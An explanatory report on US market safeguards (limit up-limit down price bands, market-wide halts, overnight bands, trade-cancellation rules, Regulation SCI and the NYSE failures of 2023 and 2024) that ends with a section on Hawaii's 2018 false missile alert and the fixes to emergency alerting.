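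In April 2011 the exchanges and FINRA proposed a replacement called limit up-limit down (LULD), which blocks trades outside a set price range instead of reacting to them. The SEC approved it as a one-year pilot on 31 May 2012, two months before Knight's failure. The first bands did not take effect until 8 April 2013, and they covered only larger stocks. Later that month, a mistaken order from Merrill Lynch sent shares of Qualys, a smaller company not yet covered, down 99%. The exchanges needed until May 2014 to cover every stock for the whole trading day. The SEC made the plan permanent in April 2019, after extending the pilot six times.

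### How the bands work

Each stock has a lower and an upper price band:

Price band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

The reference price is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. It changes only when the new average differs from the current reference price by at least 1%, and never within 30 seconds of the last change. Two data processors, which combine prices from all the exchanges, calculate and publish the bands.

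The percentage depends on the stock's previous closing price and its tier. Tier 1 contains the stocks in the S&P 500 and Russell 1000 indexes and the more heavily traded exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds whose shares trade like stocks. Tier 2 contains almost everything else.

| Previous closing price | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
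| Below $0.75 | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less |

In the last 25 minutes of the trading day, the percentages double for all Tier 1 stocks and for Tier 2 stocks priced at $3 or less. Leveraged funds, which aim to multiply the daily movement of an index or asset, have proportionally wider bands, so a fund that aims to triple its index's movement has a 30% band instead of 10%.

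The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the example of a Tier 1 stock with a reference price of $25. The stock can trade within 5% of that price, between $23.75 and $26.25.

Suppose heavy selling hits this stock. When the lowest offer price falls to $23.75, the stock enters a limit state. Nobody can trade below $23.75, but buyers can still buy at that price. If buyers take all the shares offered at $23.75 or sellers cancel their offers within 15 seconds, normal trading continues. Otherwise, the exchange that lists the stock declares a five-minute trading pause on every market. An auction then sets the price at which trading resumes.

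That price becomes the new reference price, and the bands move with it. Shares in a company that has really lost a third of its value can therefore reach their new price in a few steps, with a pause at each one. The bands slow a fall and give buyers time to appear, but they don't set a minimum price.

### Halting the whole market

The SEC approved LULD together with a second pilot, as Posner reported in *SEC Approves Two Pilot Programs to Address Market Volatility*. The second pilot revised the halts that stop all US share trading at once. The old halts applied when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell by 10%, 20% or 30%. During the Flash Crash on 6 May 2010, the Dow fell by a little over 9% at its worst, which was not enough to trigger a market-wide halt.

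The revised halts are based on the broader S&P 500. Before 3:25 p.m., a fall of 7% from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% stops it for another 15. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day. During the Flash Crash the S&P 500 was briefly down by more than 8%, so the new rule would have stopped trading, though only near the bottom of the fall.

Unlike the bands on single stocks, these thresholds stay fixed all day, so a slow fall triggers them just as a sudden one does. But they respond only to the index, and a mistake that disrupted trading in a hundred small companies would hardly move it.

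A 7% fall in the index triggered a halt on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as investors reacted to the Covid-19 pandemic. The fall did not reach the 13% threshold on any of those days. Trading stopped and restarted as the rule intended, and in July 2021 the New York Stock Exchange proposed making the halts permanent (SEC, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing*, 2021). The March falls were a response to real news, so they tested whether the halts operate correctly but not whether they help when an error moves prices.

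One objection to any visible threshold is that traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it begins, which brings it on sooner. Economists call this the magnet effect. China ran into this problem in January 2016, when it introduced a 15-minute halt at a 5% fall and a closure for the day at 7%. Falling prices triggered both on the first day, 4 January, and again on 7 January, when the market was open for less than half an hour in total. The regulator then suspended the scheme. The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so anyone still holding shares after the first halt had a strong reason to sell at once.

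Stock-level limits may have a milder form of the same problem. Cho, Russell and colleagues found in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (2003) that prices on Taiwan's exchange sped up as they approached their daily upper limit, with weaker evidence for the lower one. Taiwan's limits held for the whole day, whereas an American pause lasts five minutes, so American traders have less reason to fear being unable to trade. More than 90% of limit states under LULD end within five seconds, which is reassuring about what happens once a price reaches the band but doesn't measure how often traders pushed it there.

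### What the bands miss

The bands catch sudden jumps. Because the reference price follows recent trades, a price that falls steadily takes its own limit down with it. Take a Tier 1 stock that loses 0.8% of its value every minute, with trades spread evenly over time:

- Price after 45 minutes: 0.992⁴⁵ ≈ 0.70 of the starting price, a fall of about 30%
- Gap between the price and its five-minute average: about 2%
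- Extra gap because the reference price waits for a 1% change: up to 1%

The price is never more than about 3% below its reference price, so it never reaches the 5% band. By the same arithmetic, any steady fall slower than about 1.6% a minute would not reach the band, and a fall at that rate would halve the price in 45 minutes.

This is partly deliberate, because the exchanges wanted bands that would let prices respond to real news. A band cannot distinguish a price move caused by news from one caused by a faulty algorithm selling at an even pace.

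Price bands also let small jumps through. Merrill's mistaken order in Google shares moved the price by nearly 3%, which would not have reached a 5% band. A 3% move in a company of that size changes its market value by billions of dollars.

The bands also limit the price of a trade but not its quantity, so a firm can keep buying shares it does not want as long as sellers will trade within the range. Knight's loss came mostly from the enormous number of shares it traded. Its prices were poor but seldom absurd, and the loss was about 7% of the unwanted positions it built up.

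The SEC reported in its settlement with Knight that in 75 of the 154 stocks, Knight did more than 20% of the trading and contributed to a price move of more than 5%. In 37 of those 75, the price moved more than 10%. The bands would probably have changed little in the other 79 stocks.

Even in those 37 stocks, a band would have helped only if the price had jumped. A 10% move spread evenly over 45 minutes is about 0.2% a minute, far too slow to reach the band. Where the price did jump, a pause would have stopped Knight's trading in that stock for five minutes, but the router would have kept trading the others. Knight's staff might have realized how serious the problem was if several stocks had paused at once, but they already had a screen that showed the positions growing.

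Only the older single-stock circuit breakers were in force on the morning of Knight's malfunction, and they did not operate in the first 15 minutes of trading. The malfunction began at the opening and lasted 45 minutes, so a third of it had passed before any breaker could trigger.

### Whether the bands have reduced the harm

The bands have probably made extreme, short-lived price swings less common, but it is less certain that they work better than the breakers they replaced. In *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility* (2017), SEC economists Hughes, Ritter and Zhang looked for trades whose prices moved sharply and then quickly reversed. These reversals happened less often under LULD than before any single-stock limits existed. The economists also found some evidence that LULD improved on the single-stock breakers, but the result depended on the method. Comparisons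 between periods also can't fully separate the effect of the bands from other changes in the market.

Another SEC staff study, Moise and Flaherty's *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (2017), was less favourable. They found that the pilot had fewer trading pauses than the single-stock breakers in Tier 1 but more in Tier 2. After the plan's second phase began, Tier 1 stocks had pauses on only 18% of the days studied, while Tier 2 stocks had them every day. Cancelled trades, which they used as a stand-in for clearly erroneous ones, did not decline overall. After a pause, prices tended to return to within the earlier bands, which suggests that many pauses came from a temporary shortage of buyers or sellers rather than a lasting change in value.

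The exchanges assessed the pilot and found that the bands had reduced cancellations. They counted days on which a single stock had six or more cancelled trades, while Moise and Flaherty counted every cancelled trade. Both results could be correct if the bands prevented clusters of bad trades but not isolated ones. The clusters matter more because the Flash Crash produced thousands of them. However, the exchanges were assessing a system that they run.

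#### A bad starting price

Many of the pauses in Tier 2 resulted from how the plan originally set the first reference price for stocks that opened without a trade. It used the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer, which can be meaningless for a thinly traded stock. If the best bid is $10 and the best offer is $30, the midpoint is $20, and an ordinary trade at $11 would be far outside a 10% band.

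In 2016 the SEC approved Amendment 10, under which such a stock starts from its previous closing price. Hughes, in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the "Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan*, found that trading pauses became more than 75% less frequent after the change, with the largest decrease in Tier 2 and in the first half hour of the day. So for three years, most trading pauses were probably false alarms caused by a poor choice of starting price. The formula and the percentages had worked as designed, and only a study of the pauses could have exposed the problem. Moise and Flaherty's data predate the change, so their count of Tier 2 pauses is a poor guide to how the plan works now.

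#### The morning of 24 August 2015

The worst day for the bands, 24 August 2015, came before that repair. US stocks opened sharply lower after heavy falls in Chinese shares, and the exchanges declared nearly 1,300 trading pauses in 471 stocks and funds. Most of the pauses were in funds, some of which traded far below the value of the shares they held.

Many securities paused repeatedly. When an auction restarted trading at an unrealistic price, the new bands formed around that price and the next trades hit those bands. The bands also hindered the recovery, because they limit moves back to a sensible price as well as moves away from one. At that time they were twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of the day and narrowed at 9:45. Trading firms later told the SEC that this narrowing had interfered with prices as they recovered.

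In November 2017 the exchanges changed their rules so that no market may restart trading in a paused stock until the stock's listing exchange has held an auction. If the auction can't produce a price within the permitted range, the exchange extends the auction and gradually widens the range. The SEC (2019) reported that reopenings had gone well since then, including in the volatile markets of February 2018. But the exchanges had not yet published an analysis of the changes, and there had been no comparable day to test them.

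When the SEC made the plan permanent, it ended the double-width bands at the opening. Over 21% of all limit states and pauses had occurred in the five minutes after the bands narrowed at 9:45. The exchanges' figures suggested that using narrower bands from the start could quadruple limit states and pauses at the opening in ordinary stocks. The exchanges predicted that traders would adapt by quoting prices closer together, and the SEC accepted this but asked for evidence to follow. It described the choice as a balance between wide bands, which allow bad trades, and narrow ones, which stop prices from reflecting new information.

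#### The figures for 2025

In 2025 there were 97,195 limit states, according to the LULD Plan Operating Committee, and 11.1% of them led to a trading pause. The other 89% ended within 15 seconds, so in most cases briefly preventing trades beyond the band was enough. There were 10,763 pauses in total, about 43 a day and 22.5% more than in 2024.

Pauses are rare in large companies. The roughly 1,000 company stocks in Tier 1 together had fewer than one a day. Tier 2 company stocks priced at $3 or more made up 41% of all securities but had about 65% of the pauses. The opening is still the most unsettled time. The first 15 minutes of the day had 17% of pauses, and the rate per minute was about five times the rate between 9:45 and 3:35.

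The committee concluded that the bands needed no further adjustment. Its figures don't really settle this, because they show how often the bands took effect without distinguishing pauses that stopped a mistaken order from pauses that delayed a justified price change. The committee consists of the exchanges and FINRA. In 2019, an association of investment funds urged the SEC to add outside members.

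### Why the SEC refused narrower bands for funds

In October 2023 the exchanges proposed a 23rd amendment to the plan, which would have moved almost all exchange-traded products into Tier 1, whatever their trading volume. This would generally have halved the width of the bands for more than 2,000 products, from 10% to 5% for a fund without leverage. The exchanges argued that funds are usually steadier than single stocks and that narrower bands would stop investors from trading at bad prices. Large fund managers, including BlackRock, supported the change.

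The SEC rejected the proposal in September 2024, in an order published in the Federal Register, mainly because the exchanges had pooled the trades of all the products. About 20 heavily traded products, many of them leveraged, accounted for 76% of the trades, so the results showed little about the other 2,000 or so, many of which trade only occasionally. When a product trades rarely, more news accumulates between trades, so a large change in price may be reasonable.

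The exchanges had also reported that prices usually reversed soon after a trade outside the proposed bands, which would mean investors had traded at a bad price. Their first method exaggerated the reversals. Suppose buyers are bidding $9 for a fund and sellers are asking $11. An investor who sells gets $9, and if nothing changes, the midpoint between the two quotes is still $10 five minutes later. The exchanges compared the $9 trade with the $10 midpoint and counted a reversal, although the quotes had not changed.

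The exchanges then compared midpoints with midpoints, and on one measure the proportion of reversals fell from 74% to 52%. Short-term price movements reverse about half the time by chance, so 52% is almost no evidence of a bad price. The exchanges pointed out that over 60% of trades still reversed when they counted trades instead of shares. This is better evidence, but it came from the same pooled data.

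Their measure of volatility, how much each fund's quoted price changed from one second to the next, had a similar flaw. A fund whose quote updates once a minute shows no change in 59 seconds out of 60, so it looks stable even when its value is moving a good deal.

The SEC was right about the statistics, but the same data do not show that a 10% band suits those 2,000 products. The existing band stays by default because the law puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to change the plan. The SEC was more lenient in 2019, when it approved narrower bands at the opening based on a prediction about how traders would behave.

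### Bands for overnight trading

Until December 2026, the major US exchanges did not offer overnight trading. Investors could use private venues, and Blue Ocean handled about 85% of the overnight volume. These venues generally rejected any order more than 20% away from a fixed reference price. When the exchanges decided to open overnight, they needed a price limit for hours with few buyers and sellers, so they adopted the venues' 20% limit.

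The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), issued on 5 August, sets out the temporary bands. They apply from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. Eastern time and use two reference prices, the official closing price and the price of the last standard-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m. The lower band is 20% below the lower of the two, and the upper band is 20% above the higher. If a stock closes at $25 and rises to $27 by 7:45 p.m., it can trade overnight between $20 and $32.40.

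For stocks under $15, the bands are wider than 20% because they must be at least $3 from the reference price, or $1 if the stock closed below $1. A $10 stock can trade between $7 and $13, and a $2 stock has no effective lower limit. The exchanges wanted to avoid bands only a few cents wide, but as a result the stocks that are easiest to move have the weakest protection.

There is no automatic pause. If orders keep arriving outside the bands, the listing exchange may halt the stock, and any halt lasts for the rest of the night. The exchanges explained in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) that they did not expect enough traders to be present for a reliable auction. After August 2015, it is sensible not to restart trading at a price that almost nobody has helped to set. The drawback is that someone at the exchange has to notice the problem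 in the middle of the night and decide what to do.

One advantage of the overnight bands over the daytime ones is that they stay fixed, so they limit how far a price can move in a night as well as how fast. The stock that loses 0.8% a minute would reach its 20% limit after about 28 minutes and could fall no further before 4 a.m.

The exchanges expect the bands to affect less than 0.1% of overnight volume. They based this estimate on trading at Blue Ocean, which already rejected orders beyond 20%. Because they couldn't count the trades that would have happened outside that limit, they counted trades beyond 18% instead. This is a reasonable substitute for ordinary nights, but a poor guide to a night with a serious error or a market panic.

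Overnight trading began on schedule at 9 p.m. on Sunday 6 December 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Wall Street was up all night as 1st day of 23-hour trading* (2026). The SEC's order had expected the price bands to start on the same date. Two days before trading began, Kevin Tyrrell, the New York Stock Exchange's chief product officer, said the session would have 20% price limits, according to EconoTimes' *NYSE plans overnight stock trading with 20% price limits* (2026).

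The exchanges also accept only limit orders overnight, which name the worst price the investor will accept, according to Randall (2026) in *US exchanges launch 23/5 trading in significant shift for markets*. The orders that traded for a penny in the Flash Crash were orders to sell at any price, so this restriction removes much of that danger before the price bands apply. But an algorithm can still send a limit order with an unreasonable price.

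Neither set of bands covers the hours from 4 a.m. to 9:30 a.m. or from 4 p.m. to 8 p.m., when the exchanges are also open, so a mistaken order sent at 8 a.m. faces no LULD limit. Companies often publish their results during these hours, and the exchanges chose to end the overnight bands at 4 a.m. so that prices could respond freely to the news.

The exchanges plan to replace the temporary bands in 2027 with a version closer to the daytime system. The new bands may be narrower, and they would slide when a price stays at the limit. Sliding would let a stock's price adjust to serious overnight news, but it would also remove the fixed limit on how far a faulty algorithm can push the price before morning.

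## Cancelling mistaken trades and testing the exchanges' own software

An exchange can cancel a mistaken trade if it is clearly erroneous, meaning that its price was far enough from the prevailing price for exchange rules to allow cancellation. On the afternoon of the Flash Crash, the exchanges had to decide how large that gap had to be.

### The 60% cut-off

The exchanges' rules already set a minimum price difference for cancelling trades. For an error in a few stocks, a trade's price had to be at least 10% away from the last price before the error, or 5% for stocks above $25 and 3% for stocks above $50. For errors in five or more stocks, the minimum was 10%. The exchanges could choose a higher figure, and they chose 60%. According to PLANSPONSOR's *SEC Approves, Extends New Circuit Breakers* (2010), they cancelled nearly 21,000 trades, and exchange-traded funds had the largest share.

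For a stock that had stood at $40, the cut-off was $16. An investor who sold at $15.90 got the shares back, while one who sold at $16.10 had lost almost as much, but the sale stood. Any cut-off treats some nearly identical trades differently. Traders can plan around one they know in advance, but they could not have known this one. BATS, one of the exchanges, later told the SEC that choosing the percentage had delayed the announcement. That June, SEC chair Mary Schapiro said clear standards would provide "certainty in advance as to which trades will be broken".

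### Fixed thresholds

In September 2010, the SEC (2010) approved rules that removed most of the exchanges' choice:

| Where the error occurs | Price used for comparison | Minimum distance for cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 stocks | Usually the last trade before the error | 10%, 5% or 3%, depending on the share price |
| 5 to 19 stocks | Usually the last trade before the error | 10% |
| 20 or more stocks | A price from a time that the exchanges choose together | 30% |
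| A stock whose circuit breaker has just triggered | The price that triggered the breaker | 10%, 5% or 3%, depending on the share price |

Exchanges kept some discretion over errors in one to four stocks, where they could consider factors such as recent news. They could no longer cite "extraordinary market conditions" as a reason to cancel other trades. They could still depart from the thresholds when their own systems failed, but not when a trading firm's systems did. The SEC approved these changes as a pilot due to end that December. Twelve years later, an exchange was still asking to make the pilot permanent (SEC, 2022).

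Under these thresholds, a trade 15% away from the earlier price can be cancelled if the error hits 19 stocks, but not if it hits 20. The Investment Company Institute, which represents investment funds, warned that a trader could exploit this by provoking an error in one more stock. The SEC replied that it would pursue manipulation. A higher threshold may make sense when the whole market is falling and nobody is sure of the right price, but it also gives less relief to a firm whose error affects more stocks.

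### Why Knight had to keep its trades

Knight became that firm two years later, on 1 August 2012, when the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) identified irregular trading in 140 stocks but cancelled trades in just six, as City AM's *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades* reported. Shares in the tiny company Wizzard Software had jumped from $3.50 to $14.76, but most of the affected stocks had moved far less than the 30% needed for cancellation. Even a 10% threshold would probably have saved Knight only a small part of its loss, since the SEC linked the firm to price moves that large in only about a quarter of the stocks it traded.

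Knight wanted to cancel more trades, but the SEC held to the 2010 rules, according to *Please Tell the Regulators That There Was A Wall St Created Financial* (2012) by Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation. The piece cited the Wall Street Journal. About a decade earlier, Knight had mistakenly sold a million of its own shares, but officials agreed to void the trades and the firm suffered almost no consequences, according to a Bloomberg story, *Knight's $440 Million Loss Sealed By New Rules* (2012).

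### Who should pay for a mistake

Cancelling a trade moves the loss from the firm that erred to the people who traded with it, and can leave them worse off than if they had never traded. Suppose a firm buys shares from Knight and sells a matching futures contract, so that it neither gains nor loses if the market moves. If the exchange then cancels the share purchase, the firm still has the futures contract and will lose money if the market rises.

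GETCO, a trading firm, told the SEC that this uncertainty is worst when markets are already volatile. Firms that don't know which of their trades will stand may stop trading, or trade more to protect themselves, and either can make prices less stable. GETCO, BlackRock, Newedge and Knight itself all preferred to let mistaken trades stand at a corrected price. That would keep the other firm's hedge in place while still sparing the erring firm most of the cost of trading at bad prices. The SEC said it would keep looking for better methods and approved cancellation in the meantime.

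When exchanges cancel mistaken trades freely, firms also have less reason to prevent them. By Merrill Lynch's account, exchanges cancelled most of its erroneous trades, and the firm left its very high limits in place until the SEC investigated. This doesn't prove that expecting cancellations made Merrill careless.

The SEC defended high thresholds by arguing that exchanges should cancel a trade only when the price was so unusual that both parties should have realised something was wrong. This standard is sensible, because someone who buys a large company's shares for a penny can't reasonably expect to keep them, whereas someone who bought from Knight at 2% below the usual price had no reason to suspect a mistake. By that standard, most of the firms that traded with Knight were entitled to their profits.

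### What Regulation SCI requires

Within days of Knight's failure, newspapers reported that the SEC might require trading firms to test new software before using it and to disclose faults publicly, according to IR Impact's *New SEC testing and reporting standards expected* (2012). The rule the SEC adopted in November 2014, Regulation SCI (for "systems compliance and integrity"), instead covers exchanges, FINRA, clearing agencies, the processors that publish prices and price bands, and the larger private trading venues.

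Failures at these institutions had also given the SEC reasons to act. In 2013, a fault in the processor for Nasdaq-listed securities halted trading in them for three hours, according to American Banker's *Bank stocks among those that plunged 99% due to NYSE glitch*. Traders cannot switch to another processor when a central one fails.

Regulation SCI requires each institution to have written policies for developing, testing and monitoring its systems. The institution must stress-test them for heavy trading, check them regularly for weaknesses, keep a backup at a distant site and test its recovery plans with its members at least once a year. Every quarter, it must send the SEC a report on material changes to its systems, including planned ones. These changes do not need SEC approval, so the institution still decides whether new software is ready.

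The institution must notify the SEC of an incident immediately and follow up in writing within 24 hours. It can report incidents with little or no effect quarterly. The deadlines start when responsible staff have a reasonable basis to conclude that an incident has occurred, so they don't make staff detect incidents sooner.

### Why brokers are still outside the rule

A broker that runs a large private trading venue must follow Regulation SCI for that venue, but the rule does not cover a broker's ordinary trading systems, so it would not have covered Knight's router.

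In 2023, the SEC proposed extending these rules to the largest brokers, those with roughly $250 billion in assets or at least 10% of the trading in one of four markets, including US shares. Knight had far less than $250 billion in assets, but it handled about a tenth of US share trading, so it would have been close to the 10% threshold. The SEC argued that a systems failure at such a broker could "pose a substantial risk to the maintenance of fair and orderly markets". Better Markets had argued more broadly in 2012 that Knight's collapse showed again that financial firms cannot be trusted to police themselves.

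The industry's main objections appear in SIFMA's *Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity* (2023), a comment letter from the trade association for brokers and investment banks. SIFMA argued that an exchange has to stay open, but customers can switch to another broker at once if one broker's systems fail. It objected that a rule designed to keep exchanges running might force brokers to keep trading with their own money, when at present they may leave the market whenever they choose. It also called the thresholds arbitrary, because a broker's total assets are little indication of what its software is like and the same 10% threshold applied to four very different markets.

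SIFMA was right that customers can switch brokers during an outage, and on the day of its failure Knight sent customers to rivals to complete their orders. But the damage came from a router that kept running, and switching brokers does not stop the old broker's faulty orders. SIFMA also wrote in its letter that the SEC had not identified a problem among brokers that the proposal would solve, but Knight's failure was such a problem.

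The complaint about cost is stronger. The proposal would have covered many systems at each broker, including systems that could not send orders, and required reports on material changes. A narrower rule on how brokers test and install the software that sends orders would have addressed Knight's failure at lower cost. SIFMA suggested that if the SEC wanted to go further, it should consider extending only particular parts of the regulation.

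The SEC withdrew the whole proposal on 12 June 2025. Brokers still have a general duty under the market access rule to manage operational risk in their ordinary trading systems, but that duty had not led Knight to write an installation procedure for its router. The withdrawal also ended planned updates for the institutions already covered, including, according to Mondaq's summary, new provisions on outside vendors and cybersecurity.

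### The New York Stock Exchange's missing auctions, January 2023

Institutions that Regulation SCI does cover have still had serious failures. The NYSE normally opens each of its listed securities with an auction that matches the waiting orders at a single price. On 24 January 2023, it skipped the auction in 2,824 of 3,421 securities. The SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026) traces the failure to maintenance the night before. The exchange settled without admitting or denying the findings.

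Staff had switched on the backup trading system for the work and meant to turn it off afterwards, but they mistakenly sent the shutdown commands to the main system, which was already off. At about 11 p.m., an automatic check on the backup failed, partly because the maintenance was unfinished and partly because the backup was still running. Staff knew only about the unfinished maintenance. They manually marked the check as resolved without investigating fully or asking a supervisor.

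Soon after midnight, the main system started up alongside the backup. The backup sent out quotes with a price and quantity of zero for the 2,824 securities, which caused a data feed to record that those securities had already opened. At 1:48 a.m., staff realised that both systems were running, turned off the backup and restarted the main system. The restart erased the false records from the main system, but the data feed then sent them back. By about 3:33, staff believed they had solved the problem.

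At 9:30, the exchange went straight to ordinary trading in those securities. The first trade of the day also sets a stock's first price bands. In 84 securities, that trade was so far from prices elsewhere that trading paused almost immediately. One company's shares swung by more than 27% within milliseconds. The exchanges eventually cancelled over 4,000 trades, and the NYSE paid its members more than $5.77 million for their losses.

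The pauses were the most visible warning, but staff misread them. They confirmed that prices had stayed at the bands long enough to trigger a pause, but did not find out why the bands were in the wrong place. At 9:48, the exchange announced that all its systems were operational, and two minutes later the SEC telephoned. Staff took 39 minutes to discover the missing auctions, at 10:09, but only ten more to notify the SEC under the reporting rule.

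The SEC fined the exchange $9 million in March 2026 for breaking its own rule on opening auctions and for failing to establish the monitoring procedures that Regulation SCI requires. Staff had been checking whether each security was open for trading, but not whether its auction had taken place, so their checks missed a fault in most of the exchange's listings.

The exchange now checks that auctions have run, and the main system keeps its own record of them instead of relying on the data feed. A separate check confirms that the backup is off. Staff also need a second person's approval to mark a failed check as resolved. This rule might have prevented the failure if the second person had asked why the check failed.

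Regulation SCI requires backup systems, among other protections, and the SEC had faulted the NYSE in an earlier case for inadequate recovery plans. In 2023, the backup system itself started the problem. Exchanges still need backups, but a backup that can send live messages needs the same controls as the main system.

### When the price bands were wrong, June 2024

On 3 June 2024, the fault was in the price bands for NYSE-listed shares. A subsidiary of the exchange operates the processor that publishes these bands, and the Consolidated Tape Association (CTA) oversees it. Between 9:30 and 10:27 a.m., the processor had a problem with the bands that "may have been related to a new software release", according to a CTA statement quoted by The Stack (2024). Bangkok Post's *NYSE fixes issue that showed 99% drops, triggered trading halts* (2024) reported that about 40 stocks stopped trading when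 they should not have. More than 30 others also paused that day. Some of those pauses, such as GameStop's, seem to have been genuine, but traders had no easy way to tell genuine pauses from mistaken ones.

At about 9:50, the price of Berkshire Hathaway's Class A shares fell from around $622,000 to around $185 within seconds. The exchange halted the stock, but $185.10 remained on display as its latest price for nearly two hours, according to KION.

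Because all exchanges apply the same price bands, one faulty software release at the processor meant to contain other firms' mistakes can disrupt trading on every exchange at once. The processor therefore needs at least as much testing as the systems it protects.

The CTA ended the fault without first having to find the bug, by switching to a second data centre where a complete system still ran the previous version of the software. Knight's staff had also gone back to old code, but customers' orders still carried the flag that activated the faulty function. The CTA could have limited the harm further by automatically comparing each new band with recent trades. If the faulty bands were far from recent prices, as the $185 trades suggest, even a crude comparison would have caught them.

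The damage continued after the CTA fixed the bands. During the halt, many small investors placed orders to buy Berkshire at any price, apparently expecting to pay about $185. When trading resumed just before 11:36, the first price was $648,000. The price reached $741,971 within 98 seconds, then dropped by more than $100,000 in a single step. These figures come from *Rulemaking Suggestions in Light of the Events of June 3, 2024*, a letter to the SEC from Milan Galik, chief executive of the broker Interactive Brokers (Galik, 2024).

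The correct bands did little to slow the rise. Berkshire's band was 10%, so the first upper limit after the restart would have been about $712,800. The price still passed that level because the reference price rose with the new trades, which raised the limit.

The exchange treated the two sets of bad prices differently. It cancelled all the erroneous trades at or below $603,718.30, according to Fortune (2024). That cutoff is exactly 3% below $622,390, matching the old threshold for stocks above $50. But the exchanges refused to cancel the purchases at up to $741,971. By 2024, their rules generally barred them from cancelling a daytime trade inside the published bands, however strange the price. Interactive Brokers took over many of its customers' trades and lost about $48 million. The NYSE rejected all its claims for compensation, although Galik wrote that some other firms received payments.

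Galik, whose firm had a large loss to recover, asked the SEC to let exchanges cancel trades inside the bands in extraordinary circumstances, perhaps only when most exchanges agree. This would help when the bands fail, but it would bring back some of the uncertainty that the 2010 rules removed. Sellers who received $700,000 a share had traded on a market that the exchange had declared open, and had no part in the fault.

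Galik also observed that the exchange did not cancel the $185 trades until nearly 4 p.m., more than four hours after it had reopened the stock. A simpler remedy would have been to cancel them and correct the displayed price before the restart, so that many of the investors waiting for a bargain could have withdrawn their orders.

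## Who may send a public alert, and how false alerts are prevented and corrected

In the United States, state and local offices write alerts about local emergencies, FEMA runs the gateway that checks and forwards them, and private companies deliver them. No single regulator oversees all three. After Hawaii's false missile alert of 13 January 2018, this division limited what each federal agency could change.

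### How an alert reaches the public

| Step | What happens | Who sets the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | An officer writes the message in commercial software and selects the area | The state or local government, within FEMA's conditions for access |
| Gateway | IPAWS checks the sender and the format, then forwards the message | FEMA |
| Broadcasting | Radio, television and cable companies transmit the alert | The FCC |
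| Mobile delivery | Carriers send the alert to phones in the area | The FCC |

To become an alert originator, an agency must sign an agreement with FEMA, choose compatible software, apply for permission to send particular types of alert in a particular area, and complete online training. The number of originators has roughly doubled since 2018, to nearly 2,000. In Communications Daily's *Debate arises over budget cuts effect on federal emergency alert systems* (2025), Eddie Bertola, a consultant who trains originators, said it was unclear how many of them had training or felt confident using the system.

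According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS)* (2026), the IPAWS gateway authenticates the sender and also confirms that the message follows the Common Alerting Protocol, a standard format that many different networks can read. These checks do not verify that the message is true.

Broadcasters collect alerts from IPAWS over the internet. They also listen for alerts from other stations and repeat them, an older method that works without the internet. Nicole McGinnis, an FCC official, told senators in *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (2018) that neither broadcasters nor carriers have discretion to question whether an alert is a mistake. Some Hawaiian stations did not relay the false alert, but only because they had not set their equipment to forward such messages automatically. McGinnis understood that they were changing that setting.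 The change would help warn people of a real attack, but it would also spread another false alert to more people.

### Why the FCC could not simply order a fix

The FCC regulates in detail how carriers deliver alerts. For example, carriers must cover the whole area that an alert specifies and overshoot it by no more than a tenth of a mile. There are exceptions for older networks, older phones, and phones with location services turned off.

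The FCC has no such control over how a state emergency office works. Its rules forbid anyone to transmit the alert codes outside a real emergency or an authorised test, but they don't set out how an office should avoid an honest mistake. In *Emergency Alert System; Wireless Emergency Alerts* (July 2018), the FCC proposed that each state's alerting plan should include procedures for preventing and correcting false alerts, though state and local agencies would have supplied these "at their discretion". The FCC also asked whether it should act itself or whether FEMA or the local offices would be better placed to.

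FEMA has stronger control because it decides who can use IPAWS. Before 2018, it had not used this power to require safe software, and vendors only had to show that their products could write and send a properly formatted message. In 2015, FEMA recommended that vendors let users preview and cancel alerts, but some never added these functions. The city of Monterey Park, California, once sent a live message when it meant to send a test, and its software had no way to cancel it.

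DHS OIG recommended in November 2018 that FEMA require vendors to include such functions and to train their customers. FEMA agreed to write both requirements into its agreements with alert originators by the end of October 2019. This put the duty on the agencies buying the software, because they sign the agreements.

### What was missing in Hawaii

The FCC's investigators found that one person could send a missile alert without anyone else's approval. According to TV Technology, officers used the same log-in for tests and live alerts, and the software's confirmation prompt had no special wording to show that a message would go to the public.

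The drill had no proper supervision. The night supervisor mentioned it to the day supervisor only minutes beforehand. The day supervisor thought it was for the night shift and so was not in the room when it began. The night supervisor then played a recording that departed from the agency's script. Hawaii also ran an unusually large number of drills without notice. Other emergency agencies told the investigators they would not tolerate a drill without proper supervision.

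Hawaii also had no correction ready, and the agency's timeline shows how the 33 minutes between the cancellation and the full correction passed:

- 14 minutes before staff first called FEMA, at 8:26, and left a message
- 4 minutes before they reached someone at FEMA
- 15 minutes to get advice, write a correction and send it

A prepared correction would have removed most of this delay, because staff knew within minutes that there was no missile. They spent the time finding out which type of message to use and creating it. Calls from the public had also overwhelmed the agency's phone lines. Staff had access to government services that give emergency workers priority on phone networks, but none reported using them, according to *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018), a news summary republished by NPSTC, a public safety communications council.

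Hawaii's own investigation blamed weak management controls and poor software design as well as human error. It also found that the officer who sent the alert had confused drills with real events before, as reported in Inside Towers' *FCC Considers Next Steps After False Hawaii WEA, EAS Alert*. The agency dismissed the officer and made several changes:

- Two people must activate and verify every missile alert, including tests.
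- A supervisor must oversee every drill.
- Staff have templates for correcting false alerts.
- A new command can cancel an alert within seconds.
- The software vendor was asked to improve the next version.
- The state suspended its missile drills.

Suspending the drills removed the immediate source of the error, but it also left staff without practice. The FCC recommended regular drills in a closed system, such as FEMA's alert-testing laboratory, where a mistake cannot reach the public.

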